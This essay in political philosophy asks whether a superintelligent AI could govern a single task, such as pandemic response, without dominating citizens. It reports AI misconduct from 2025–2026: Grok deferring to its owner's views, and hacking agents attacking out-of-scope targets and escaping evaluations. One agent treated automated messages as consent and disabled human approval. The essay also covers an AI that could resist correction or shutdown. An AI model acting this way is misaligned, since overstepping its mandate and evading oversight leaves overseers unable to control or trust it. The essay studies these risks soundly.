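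The case for automation is strongest for something like a traffic camera, which leaves almost nothing to judgment, but people would want a superintelligence because it could make judgments that nobody can reduce to rules. Weighing an outbreak in one city against a lost school year in another, for example, requires discretion. If the superintelligence simply followed detailed instructions, whoever wrote them would hold that discretion. If it used its own judgment, the office would again have something like an occupant.

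Sparks and Jayaram notice this possibility but set it aside. They doubt that it makes sense to blame or resent an automated system. In a footnote, they add that a highly advanced AI with "something equivalent to a will" would be different, but they consider this remote from their concerns. Their argument that machines cannot dominate anyone also depends on machines having no will, so it would not cover such an AI either. An empty office is therefore possible in principle, but an office held by a superintelligence might not be empty, because humans could rule through the system or the system could have reasons of its own.

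### Humans who rule through the system

Müller (2023), in *Political Equality and Algorithmic Rule*, objects to the idea that algorithms could solve Kolodny's problem. She accepts that they could make government more predictable and less discriminatory. But the people who deploy them would still have power over everyone else, though they could exercise it only through algorithmic rules.

Sparks and Jayaram reply that even if a system only transmits the will of the officials who set it up, it is better to live under general decisions that those officials made in advance than under a new decision in every case. They quote the republican philosopher Frank Lovett, who argues that public rules let people plan their lives without currying favor with the powerful. They admit that this is not enough. If a bank's loan algorithm encodes the bankers' interests, for example, the customers are still under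 the bankers' power. A public system should therefore come from the people's representatives, rely only on reasons that everyone can accept, and let citizens contest its decisions.

The reply also assumes that the rules will not change overnight. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) describes an overnight change in an answer from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk was displeased and said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns. A minister who wanted a thousand civil servants to change their advice by morning would have to persuade or replace them, and some would probably tell the press.

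Musk's control had limits, however. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, to different versions of Grok. They recreated older versions by restoring xAI's earlier system prompts, or standing instructions. According to the results quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), xAI's updates had moved the answers to more than half of the questions to the right by July 11, 2025, particularly on government and the economy. But the answers to about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left, although Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke".

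These results show how many answers moved but not how far they moved, and nobody has to obey a chatbot's opinions. They still suggest that an owner can have a lot of control over a system without being able to make it say exactly what he wants. Incomplete control is little comfort to the people subject to it. A lord still has power over his tenants when his bailiffs sometimes misunderstand him, and if a government relied on a system like Grok, the system's owner would have far more influence than anyone else over what the government did.

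An owner can also rule through general instructions, without ever complaining about a particular answer. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how the companies want their models to behave. Broadly, both rank the company's own rules above instructions from businesses that build products on the models, and those instructions above the wishes of ordinary users. Such a ranking is not corrupt in itself, because instructions conflict and something has to settle which of them prevails.

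Impersonal Justification would still require a reason for putting the company at the top that does not depend on the model being its product. Ownership may be reason enough for a writing assistant, much as people accept that a shopkeeper runs her own shop. It would be a poor reason for letting a company write the highest rules of a system that could quarantine a city. Even a company that promised to give its own interests no weight would remain above everyone else if it alone could change the promise.

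Lazar gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic in which nobody needs to have been selfish. Health authorities wanted smartphone apps that could identify people who had been near an infected person. The apps would probably have worked best together with human contact tracers, but this could have required a central database of everyone's contacts. The apps also needed a Bluetooth protocol that Google and Apple were developing, and the companies chose a decentralized design, which protected privacy but could not assist the human tracers. Lazar objects that two companies made this tradeoff for everybody, when the public health authorities of democracies should have made it. He sets aside whether the companies struck the right balance.

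A task-bound authority could raise the same problem on a larger scale. It might treat every patient impartially while relying on its engineers' view of how much privacy is worth. The engineers would gain nothing and might have thought about it very carefully, but the residents would be living under a choice the engineers had made for them. Removing the commissioner would then have moved her discretion to engineers working out of public view.

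### Reasons of the system's own

A superintelligence might give extra weight to its own continued operation, to other copies of itself, or to the company that made it, much as a human ruler might favor his children. Kolodny's pronoun "my" helps identify such reasons. A superintelligence in charge of a pandemic response could properly protect a data center because hospitals depend on it. If it protected the data center because its own copies ran there, it would have a personal reason, or something that works like one. Patients who lost electricity as a result would be affected in the same way whether or not the superintelligence was conscious.

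Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, showed behavior resembling this kind of favoritism. According to The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025), it sometimes looked up Musk's position on an issue before giving its own opinion. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behavior on his first attempt. He asked the chatbot for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Its visible reasoning included a search for Musk's posts on the subject and a remark that his stance "could provide context, given his influence", and it answered "Israel".

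Grok's behavior was inconsistent. Willison mentions that when another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked which side one *should* support, Grok did not give the one-word answer he requested, but searched more widely and wrote a long comparison of the arguments on both sides. These conversations show that Grok sometimes deferred to Musk, but they are too few to show how often.

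Willison found no instruction that would explain it. The system prompt instructed Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question and did not mention Musk. He guesses that Grok often looked for Musk's view when asked for its own because it had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI similarly said that the model reasoned that it had no opinions because it was an AI, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company". If this is right, Grok gave weight to Musk's opinion because he owned the company that built it, not simply because he was a well-informed commentator.

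It is less clear whose reason this was. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI soon added to the prompt that deferring to its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". If we take the company at its word, nobody had told Grok to defer to Musk. There is also little evidence that Grok had any goal that deferring to him would serve. The behavior may have been an unintended by-product of training.

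Even so, Musk's opinions could change Grok's answers in a way most other people's could not. Kolodny's account covers this, because someone can have more power than others without meaning to use it. If one person's opinions had the same influence on a government system, that person might become the citizens' superior without being appointed or asking for the position. The objection about human rulers and the objection about the system's own reasons would then both apply, because the system's partiality would give a human being power.

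According to Willison, xAI also added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis", and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, the company or earlier versions of Grok. This is close to a written version of Kolodny's Duty to Exclude. But it was only an instruction, and The Decoder reports that xAI was still working on a fix to the model itself. A model that needs such an instruction is better with it than without it, but it is not yet impartial, and xAI could remove the instruction.

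A later episode is harder to interpret. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that Grok claimed Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. Musk blamed adversarial prompting, meaning that users had worded their questions to provoke such answers. He may have been right, since chatbots often go along with leading questions. Someone could have tested this by asking Grok equally leading questions about the heads of other companies. If it had praised them just as absurdly, the episode would show that Grok flatters people when prompted, but not that it favors its owner.

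### Right decisions for the wrong reasons

Suppose the pandemic authority has to order one of two vaccines that are equally safe and effective, cost the same, and will arrive on the same day. It orders one of them because the company that built the authority also owns the vaccine's supplier. No patient is worse off, and an auditor who checked the decision against the medical evidence would find nothing wrong with it. But like the boss in Car Wash, the authority has made a permissible decision for an improper reason.

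This violates Least Discretion even though it leaves nobody worse off, because the authority can protect public health just as well without considering who owns the firm. The authority would also violate Least Discretion if it deferred to its owner's views on a contested question, even if those views happened to be correct, because its reason for giving people the right answer would be that its owner believed it.

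Kolodny uses this idea to explain why stories about benevolent masters are so disturbing. Republicans often describe a master who leaves his slave alone because it pleases him, or because the slave has stayed in his favor. Kolodny thinks this disturbs people because the master's reason is his own pleasure, which could not justify anyone's power, and not because his mood might change. By this standard, a sovereign that spared a town from quarantine because its people had been grateful would wrong them even if sparing the town was the right decision, and it would give less grateful towns reason to worry.

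It is hard to prove that a human official acted on an improper reason, because nobody can make her decide the same case again without knowing whose nephew is involved. It may be easier with an AI. Investigators could give copies of the pandemic authority the same choice many times and change only which vaccine comes from the affiliated firm. If the choice changes with the firm while every medical fact stays the same, ownership is affecting the decision. They could test the influence of advice the same way, by telling some copies that a recommendation came from the owner and others that it came from an unknown doctor.

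A record of real decisions can also provide evidence. If a fair coin settled twenty ties between an affiliated firm and a rival, the chance that the affiliated firm would win all twenty is

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

or about one in a million. A run like that would rule out chance but not every innocent explanation. The affiliated firm might have a better delivery record, for instance, or the authority might always choose the name that comes first in the alphabet. Choosing by alphabet would be silly, but it would not put anyone in charge. Investigators would have to change these features separately to see which of them made the difference.

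The authority's own explanation would be weaker evidence. Human officials who favor a relative seldom record that as their reason, and although Grok's record of its reasoning mentioned Musk, a more capable system might leave this out. A superintelligence might also see differences between the two vaccines that no human could detect, so an apparent tie might not be one. Repeating the choice with the owners exchanged avoids some of these problems. If only the owner's name has changed and the order changes with it, a hidden medical difference cannot be the reason.

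But the method works only if the authority cannot tell the repeated cases from real ones, and it reveals only the kinds of favoritism that someone has thought to look for. For ties that people can recognize, the law could more simply require the authority to draw lots in public, which would leave it no discretion to misuse.

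## Limiting superintelligent authority to a task

Even if the pandemic authority broke ties by drawing lots, its mandate would still have to specify which matters it may decide. Of the factors on Kolodny's list, a legislature could most directly write three into an AI's mandate: limits of time and place, limits of content, and freedom to exit. Someone must also enforce each limit, and with a superintelligence it is often harder to identify who could do that than to decide what the limit should be.

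### Time, place, content and exit

The pandemic authority's powers could begin when a legislature declares an emergency and lapse after ninety days unless the legislature votes to renew them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) discusses a similar rule in the Roman republic. In an emergency the Senate could appoint a dictator for at most six months, and only to preserve the existing constitution. Cincinnatus, who took the post in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost thinks the rule worked because a dictator lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him for refusing. Modern emergency powers have often lasted longer than the emergencies that prompted them.

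An AI might have no reputation to lose, and it isn't obvious when an epidemic has ended. If legislators rely on the AI's own estimate of whether the outbreak is over, the AI in effect decides how long it governs. A separate panel of epidemiologists could make the estimate instead, but legislators would then have to trust the panel over a system that is better at epidemiology.

A limit on location could confine the authority to regions with an outbreak, or to settings such as schools, hospitals and airports. Local governments and courts could enforce this fairly easily, since a mayor would notice orders arriving in a town with no cases. The limit protects people inside the region less, since a quarantine order applies even in their homes.

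A law can restrict the authority's purpose or the orders it may give. If the law told the authority to do whatever would best reduce infections, its purpose would be narrow, but it could still ban election rallies or censor rumors about vaccines. A closed list of permitted orders is much tighter. The authority could close schools, impose quarantines and rank patients for a scarce vaccine, but do nothing else, even when something else would save lives. Courts could strike down any other order, and police officers and nurses could refuse to carry it out. Their refusal may matter more than a court ruling because it comes before the harm. But no one is in a position to refuse if the orders go straight to machines, such as software that locks the doors of a quarantined building.

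Exit helps least, because a quarantine that anyone could leave at will would be useless. The law could offer partial exits, such as a choice between isolating at home and in a hotel. A region could also withdraw from the arrangement if it kept enough epidemiologists and hospital planners to manage without the AI, but a resident who wanted to withdraw could not do so if the neighbors voted to stay. Exit is much easier in some other areas, such as education, where parents could choose between AI-run and human-run schools and switch after a bad year.

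The sovereign does badly on all of these factors, mostly because it has final authority. A constitution might give it a ten-year term, but if no institution can overrule it, it can extend the term. If some institution can refuse the extension, that institution has final authority and the AI is not a sovereign. Limiting the sovereign to public matters has the same problem, because it would also decide which matters are public and could include what a church teaches. It governs the whole country, where most people spend their lives. Other countries might accept emigrants, but the sovereign could close the border, and leaving would achieve little if the other countries had installed similar systems.

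### When one agent is best at everything

Passengers lose nothing when a flight attendant's authority is limited to her task, since she would be no better than they are at running the rest of their lives. Limiting a superintelligence's authority in the same way would leave people worse off in almost every other area, which brings two of Kolodny's conditions into conflict. If an AI would do better than people in every office, then every office held by a human fails Impersonal Justification, which compares an office with its alternatives. But if an AI held every office, its authority would have no limit of content.

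To illustrate the conflict, suppose we could rate from 0 to 100 how well each institution's decisions serve the public interest.

| Matter | Human institutions | AI | AI's lead | Human score plus 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | 70 | 95 | 25 | 90 |
| Courts | 60 | 90 | 30 | 80 |
| Schooling | 75 | 85 | 10 | 95 |

On Impersonal Justification alone, the AI takes over all three. Kolodny's preference for more equal arrangements only breaks ties, and there are none here. Now suppose it is worth 20 points in itself that humans make a decision. Humans should then keep a matter whenever

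human score + 20 ≥ AI score

Only schooling stays in human hands, by 95 to 85. The AI still scores higher on pandemic response, by 95 to 90, and on courts, by 90 to 80. The bonus would have to be at least 25 points to keep pandemic response in human hands and at least 30 to keep the courts.

A fixed bonus leaves people in charge of whatever they do nearly as well as the AI, which may not be what they most want to decide. A society that cared above all about judging its own members would lose control of its courts first, because its courts have the lowest score. The AI's authority could also grow. If it improved until it scored 100 on everything, its lead in schooling would grow to 25 points, and it would take over the schools too. Rost expects something similar in politics. Legislatures would see how well the system did in its first field and give it another, each time through an ordinary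 democratic vote. Rost proposes constitutional rigidity, which would make further transfers difficult even when they looked sensible.

A fixed bonus also treats each transfer as if it were the only one. People probably lose little by handing over one matter and a great deal by handing over the last. Suppose that the first transfer costs 10 points, the second 30 and the third 50. The best choices for one, two and three transfers would then give these net gains:

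- Courts: 30 − 10 = 20
- Courts and pandemics: 55 − 40 = 15
- All three: 65 − 90 = −25

The best arrangement now gives the AI a single task, although that task is running the courts rather than fighting pandemics. A penalty that rises with each additional office fits the idea of task-bound authority better than a fixed bonus does, because the objection to giving the AI another office depends on how many it already has.

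Kolodny could reply that his conditions don't conflict because he does not require all of them at once. In a footnote to *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, he notes that teachers and flight attendants might satisfy Impersonal Justification and Least Discretion even if they had other kinds of power. In the book, those two conditions apply to inequalities that people cannot or should not limit more directly. This reply works for human officials, who are usually good at only a few things, so people can limit their powers without losing much. With an AI that is best at everything, people would always have a reason not to impose the limit. Unless a limit has value apart from its results, the simpler factors would always give way to that reason.

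### What human decision might be worth

People benefit from making decisions together. Parents who sit on a school board, for example, learn to argue and compromise. But a proper score for the public interest would already include these benefits, so adding 20 points for them would count them twice.

If nobody can be inferior to a machine, and no engineers or owners rule through it, the extra points cannot come from the claim against inferiority. That claim would then be a reason to prefer the AI to a human judge, just as it was a reason to prefer the AI to the vaccine commissioner.

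A more promising source is the principle of subsidiarity, which holds that decisions belong at the lowest competent level. Rost takes two versions of this idea from the philosopher Andreas Follesdal. One assigns authority to the lowest level that can exercise it effectively. The other treats self-government as valuable in itself, so a community may have good reason to decide matters that mainly affect its own members even if a higher authority would decide them better. The value of self-government could justify extra points for human decision, with more for questions such as what a school teaches, which depend partly on how a community wants to live, than for questions such as how a virus spreads.

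Even so, the people who value self-government may not be the ones it harms. If a society keeps its courts, it gives up 30 points, and much of that loss may fall on defendants whom human judges wrongly convict. They could reasonably ask why they should spend years in prison so that other people can govern themselves. Bad schooling mostly harms children, who have no vote. Extra points for human decision are easier to defend when the people who want to decide also bear the losses, as club members do when they run their club inefficiently but enjoy running it.

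Taken literally, the effectiveness version needs no extra points, because it requires human institutions only to be competent, not to be the best. If a score of 65 counts as competent, humans keep pandemics and schooling and only the courts go to the AI, but if the standard is 80, all three go. Rost thinks that this version supports giving a superintelligence some role, and that it could be used to show human institutions incapable of handling more and more problems. The second claim would follow if competence meant coming close to the best available performance. On a fixed standard, a health agency that scores 70 does not become incompetent just because a machine scores 95. But standards rarely stay fixed; for example, surgeons in 1800 could count as competent while operating with unwashed hands, which nobody would accept now.

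Somebody also has to judge whether the lower level is competent. In the European Union, national parliaments can object that a proposed law should be left to the member states. If objections reach a third of the parliaments' votes within eight weeks, the European Commission has to review the proposal, but may still go ahead with it. According to Rost, objections first reached this threshold in 2012, when twelve parliaments opposed a proposed regulation on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because of a lack of support among the governments in the Council.

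An AI that could overrule such objections would be judging the limits of its own authority, so Rost suggests enforceable boundaries with independent review. The need for independent review also gives people a reason to keep the courts. The invented scores leave this reason out because in them the three matters are separate, but human courts are among the few institutions that could stop the pandemic authority from exceeding its mandate. If the AI ran both, it would hear complaints about its own orders.

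### A narrow mandate with wide effects

A typical central bank has one main goal, stable prices, and relies mostly on one tool, an interest rate. That rate affects what families pay on their mortgages, how many people lose their jobs and how cheaply the government can borrow. Democracies still accept central banks as limited authorities. Rost cites Paul Tucker's conditions for delegating power to such agencies, which include a clear and limited mandate, transparency and explicit constraints on scope. Legislators can check whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and appoint new ones later.

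Central banks are also limited in ways that their mandates don't specify. A bank that raises interest rates to slow inflation cannot choose which town will lose its factory, and it is poor at forecasting such effects. A superintelligence in charge of pandemic response might be able to target its measures more precisely and forecast their effects much better.

Suppose that every week it finds three plans that would reduce infections equally well but would close different districts. Over ten weeks it could choose among

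3¹⁰ = 59,049

sequences of plans, all of them within its mandate. Some would bankrupt one port and enrich another, and some would keep more of one party's voters at home on election day. By stipulation, the authority has no wish to swing the election. But if it can foresee how each sequence would affect the result, it cannot choose a sequence without knowing whom it is helping.

Least Discretion might require the authority to draw lots among the plans, as it could for tied vaccines. But it would be perverse to risk bankrupting a port by lottery when the authority could foresee and avoid this without making anyone sicker. If the authority considers the side effects, however, it is making economic policy under a health mandate. It could instead publish the plans with their predicted side effects and let an elected body choose. This is probably the best answer for decisions that can wait a day,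 although the authority would still make much of the choice if it narrowed several hundred plans to three.

Rost raises the related problem that complex matters do not divide neatly by subject, so an agent that sees how they are connected has a reason to extend its reach to coordinate them. Rost proposes an independent body to rule on where each mandate ends. Such a body could easily recognize that an order to postpone an election exceeds a health mandate. It would find it much harder to recognize that the authority closed schools partly to affect an election, because the closure would also be a good health measure. A narrow mandate can therefore limit a superintelligence's orders much more than it limits their effects.

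### Whether present systems keep to their scope

In 2026, several AI agents went beyond the narrow tasks they had been assigned in tests of their hacking ability. In July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that autonomous agents had breached its systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that OpenAI later confirmed the agents had broken out of one of its internal evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that difficult problems from a hacking benchmark were central to the incident.

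The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported the same month that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A week later it discovered that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organizations. Willison quotes its technical paper, which reports 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. The attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, did no harm. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the tests were deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. OpenAI adds that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack but gave no explicit rules for using the internet. The incident is therefore weaker evidence that the agents would break a clearly stated limit, though any real mandate would also have gaps.

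In September AISI published results from simulations of this kind of overreach. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The simulation could not affect live systems, and the testers had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

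Clearer instructions greatly reduced the behavior but did not eliminate it. In other AISI figures from the system card, Astra attacked targets outside the scope in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 percent) when they ruled out such access more explicitly. Astra asked for permission in 81 percent of cases, but in 27 percent it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, sometimes even though it had recognized that they were automated. Similarly, requiring a pandemic authority to ask parliament before exceeding its mandate would achieve little if the authority treated an automatic acknowledgment as consent.

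In OpenAI's own tests, also run without the usual safeguards, Astra behaved better than Sol. In one, the company placed an off-limits target near very difficult hacking problems. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the target in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra never did. In another, the models met warnings such as "access denied" errors during office work. Sol tried to get around them in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. OpenAI cautions that a model with no failures in one test may still fail elsewhere, as Astra did in AISI's tests.

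OpenAI also simulated 54,218 coding tasks based on its employees' work. Its monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one case, a user wanted an automated helper to check code every hour and fix problems. Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off the requirement for a human to approve each action. OpenAI thinks such behavior generally comes from eagerness to finish a task and from treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. A conscientious official could overstep for the same reasons, without wanting power.

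The simulated results are an uncertain guide to real conduct. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and if it attacked only targets that it correctly believed were fake, the results are much less worrying. But a model can be wrong about this. Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet, and they gained access to real organizations' systems. Anthropic then used Claude to review 9.2 million test transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, and it found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. This suggests that serious cases are rare, although even one may do great harm if the system can quarantine a city.

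Later in September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after pausing training of its most capable systems and cutting off their internet access. Its system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment evaluations, but also more signs that the model could tell when it was being tested, which makes good results harder to trust.

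These models are also getting better at breaking through technical barriers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. The models were assigned to break in, so the result is not evidence that they ignore limits. The test also had no human defenders, and the models' safeguards were off. But AISI found that a mistake in the network's setup had given the models an easier route than it intended, and the people who build barriers around a superintelligence could make mistakes too.

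None of these systems is a superintelligence, and a test designed to tempt a hacking agent is a poor guide to how often a public authority would exceed its mandate. A superintelligence would presumably understand its instructions better and would not mistake an automated message for permission. But it would probably be better at getting past any barrier people built. If no barrier could hold it, its authority over pandemics would end wherever it chose to stop. Its subjects would depend on its restraint, like the people whose epidemic manager could have taken over the treasury at any time but never wanted to.

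## Holding a superintelligent authority to account

People depend less on a ruler's restraint if they can find out what the ruler is doing, demand reasons for it, and act when the reasons are bad. Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, calls these transparency, answerability and sanctionability, the three parts of accountability. Suppose the pandemic authority closes a town's schools for six weeks. The authority is transparent if parents can see the order and the evidence and reasoning behind it. It is answerable if it also has to defend the closure to a body that can question it, such as a legislative committee. It is sanctionable if the committee can narrow its powers or replace the system when the defense is poor.

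In a central bank, one of these parts can make up for weakness in another. Even if the bank reveals little about how it reached a decision, legislators can question its leaders and replace them later. They don't need to be better economists than the bankers to do this, because they have economists on their staff.

Overseers need different abilities for each part of accountability. They can use published reasons only if they, or experts they trust, can understand them. To judge an answer at a hearing, they must know enough to notice when it is evasive. Imposing a sanction takes much less knowledge but a lot of power. A parent who cannot understand a model of the epidemic can still vote to end the authority's mandate, but the vote works only if the authority then has to stop.

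Sanctions on people also work as threats. The manager of Ingham's cooperative applies the workers' criteria because she would otherwise lose her job, but an AI may have no income or career to protect. Rost adds that replacing personnel has no equivalent when the agent is not a person. That claim seems hasty, because a government could retrain an AI or install a different one. Either step could remove a bad decision-maker even if the threat of it had never affected the AI's decisions.

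Overseers must also know when a sanction is deserved. Ingham points out that a representative who follows his own whims may have nearly the same record at election time as one who looks after his constituents. Voters then cannot tell which one to remove. The same could happen with an AI, especially if its mistakes were too subtle for people to find.

### Appeals to a body that people control equally

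Kolodny's tempering factors include an appeal to a higher decision made on equal terms. People can hold an authority to account without such an appeal. If three doctors review the pandemic authority's orders, the authority has to answer to them, but a resident who appeals to them has three more people above her. Kolodny's factor requires a higher body that residents control on equal terms, such as a legislature that can replace the doctors or change their rules. An appeal to a second copy of the AI might catch some mistakes, but it would not give residents any control either.

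Human appeals face a difficulty if the authority is usually right. Suppose each case has a right and a wrong answer, the authority gets 95 percent of cases right, and a human panel gets 80 percent right. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree in two kinds of case:

- Authority right, panel wrong: 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19
- Authority wrong, panel right: 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04

The authority is right in 19 of every 23 disagreements. A panel that had no other information and cared only about getting the right answer should therefore uphold every order. Residents would soon stop appealing, and the authority's decisions would be final in practice.

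The calculation applies only to questions that the authority answers better than the panel does. A court may be just as good at deciding whether the mandate permits an order. A resident may be able to correct the authority's facts, for example because she moved out of the infected building a month ago. And if people are entitled to set public ends for themselves, a legislature may decide that a small reduction in deaths does not justify the loss of a school term, and better forecasting would not show that decision to be a mistake. Appeals on these grounds could succeed often enough to be worth making.

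Appeals would also have to be quick. A resident gains little if her quarantine lasts two weeks and a court takes three to hear her case. Suspending every disputed quarantine until the hearing would defeat the purpose of quarantine, so some appeals could only change the rule for the next outbreak. Under the superintelligent sovereign, even that change would depend on the sovereign's consent. It could set up an appeals office and obey most of the office's rulings, but by definition it would keep final authority.

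### Lazar on the duty to explain

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that anyone who uses computers to govern people owes them explanations. Good decisions show only that someone is using power for good ends. People also need to know that the power is used in the right way and by someone who has the right to use it. Lazar therefore proposes a publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine whether those who govern them meet these standards.

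Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables. A computer chooses them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day, a constable tells you to pick up some litter that you did not drop. The computer did choose him, but nobody can prove it. Lazar thinks the town has tried to give the constable authority and failed.

Lazar also argues that equality requires publicity. Social relations partly consist in how people understand them, so he concludes that if you cannot tell whether you are being treated as an equal, you are not. This may go too far. Suppose old records show that a secretive vaccine committee gave every patient's claim the same weight. The patients would probably say that it had treated them as equals all along, although they could not have known it. They could still complain that they had spent years taking their equal treatment on trust, and that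 complaint is enough to support a duty to explain.

Citizens need to know which rules a system applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated similar cases alike, and whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result. They also need to know which people shaped the decision and who authorized them. Officials can meet this duty without publishing every technical detail. Australia's automated "Robodebt" system, for example, sent thousands of people notices to repay welfare benefits. A class action revealed that the system had averaged their incomes. Lazar says it should not have applied that rule, and people could object to it without being able to read the software.

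Lazar thinks officials owe these explanations mainly to the whole political community. If the authority quarantines an infected family without following its own procedures, the family may have no complaint, because it should have been in quarantine anyway. But everyone else has reason to object, because they authorized the authority to act only under those procedures.

A natural objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would choose a mysterious drug that works over a well-understood one that works less well. Lazar replies that drugs are a special case. Researchers can test them in randomized trials, and patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors and to believe that their doctors' interests align with their own. Much of government is different. If a judge jails a defendant because an algorithm predicts he would be rearrested, nobody can check what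 he would have done if released.

Researchers could test the pandemic authority's method of allocating vaccines, but they could not rerun an outbreak in one town with the schools open. Both imagined systems are competent and well-meaning by stipulation, so Lazar's case against them has to rest on what people lose when they cannot understand good decisions. He compares a man who runs his life by horoscopes and happens to do well with someone who makes the same choices and knows why they are right. Lazar thinks the first is less self-determining, and that the same is true of a society that relies on a system it cannot understand.

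The comparison is not quite fair to a superintelligence, which would be right through skill, while the astrologer is right by luck. People often follow reliable advice without understanding it. A woman who takes an antibiotic on her doctor's advice has not handed over control of her life, even if she knows no chemistry. But if she chose her job, her husband and her friends on advice she could not understand, she would know that her adviser was reliable but not why she was living as she did. A society that relied on an AI for pandemic response would be like the woman taking the antibiotic, and a society under the sovereign would be close to the woman who let her adviser choose her job, husband and friends.

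A superintelligence might also explain its decisions so persuasively that people would think they understood them when they did not. Lazar distinguishes justified understanding from the mere feeling of understanding, which conspiracy theorists also have. If a system could persuasively defend either closing a school or keeping it open, parents would feel well informed in both cases. They would need a way to check the explanation that did not depend on how convincing it was, such as changing one fact and seeing whether the decision changed.

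### Rost's argument from comparable minds

Lazar assumes that officials could explain enough if they tried, but Rost doubts that a superintelligence could. He argues that theories of government have always presupposed "cognitive comparability", a rough likeness between the minds of rulers and ruled. For example, a judge may write a 200-page opinion that few people finish, but a diligent reader could follow it.

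Rost separates reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw all of it. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, is an example of the first kind. Its developer kept its workings secret, but they are simple enough for people to understand. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult it when sentencing, provided they received warnings about its limitations. Disclosure or better research tools could solve the problem of hidden reasoning, but they could not help if a superintelligence governed well because it reasoned in ways that no human could.

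Rost's paper is a preprint, and he presents it as political theory, not a forecast. The system he considers resembles the task-bound authority. A constitution limits it to one domain, humans can override or dissolve it, its mandate needs regular renewal, and it at least tries to do its job. He assesses it on six dimensions and considers a proposal inadequate if it fails on any one of them.

| Dimension | Requirement | Problem with a superintelligence | Rost's classification |
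|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the justification for its power | They cannot follow its reasoning | Structural, needs new theory |
| Accountability | It gives reasons, answers questions and faces sanctions | Overseers cannot evaluate its answers, and it may evade sanctions | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Humans can correct it or shut it down | It may be able to resist | Depends on technical progress, but open to dispute |
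| Non-domination | People can contest and control its power | Its superior abilities give it power they cannot control | Structural, needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It decides only what lower levels cannot | Its success leads people to give it more tasks | Structural, better design may help |
| Resilience | Other institutions can cope if it fails | Everything depends on a single system | Structural, better design may help |

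Rost calls a failure structural if it would persist however engineers built the system. He finds four such failures and thinks institutional design might repair two of them. An independent body could enforce the limits of the mandate, and several AI systems could check one another so that a single fault would not be catastrophic. He thinks the failures of legitimacy and non-domination are harder to repair. When human officials dominate people, republicans can reform the institution, but reform would not change the difference in ability between people and a superintelligence.

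Rost also argues that previously independent checks would begin to fail together. Citizens must be able to understand an authority's reasoning for its power to be legitimate, evaluate its performance for it to be accountable, and contest its decisions to avoid being dominated by it. He sees these as forms of a single ability, which people would lose if the authority's mind were too far beyond theirs. The parts of accountability would fail together for the same reason. A secretive central bank still faces hearings and new appointments. But legislators who could not follow a superintelligence's reasons could not judge its testimony, so they would not know when to replace it. Rost still lists accountability among the problems that technical progress might solve, though he admits this may understate the difficulty.

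### Whether people have to understand what they oversee

Much of Rost's conclusion follows from his definitions. He calls a difference in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough for the usual checks to work, so the usual checks fail by definition whenever the difference is radical. A critic could accept this and still deny that a superintelligence would be radically superior in any particular job. Rost considers the objection that he has built in the negative result, and replies that his framework gives mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that not every institution fails under the framework, but it leaves open whether a superintelligence with a suitable task could pass.

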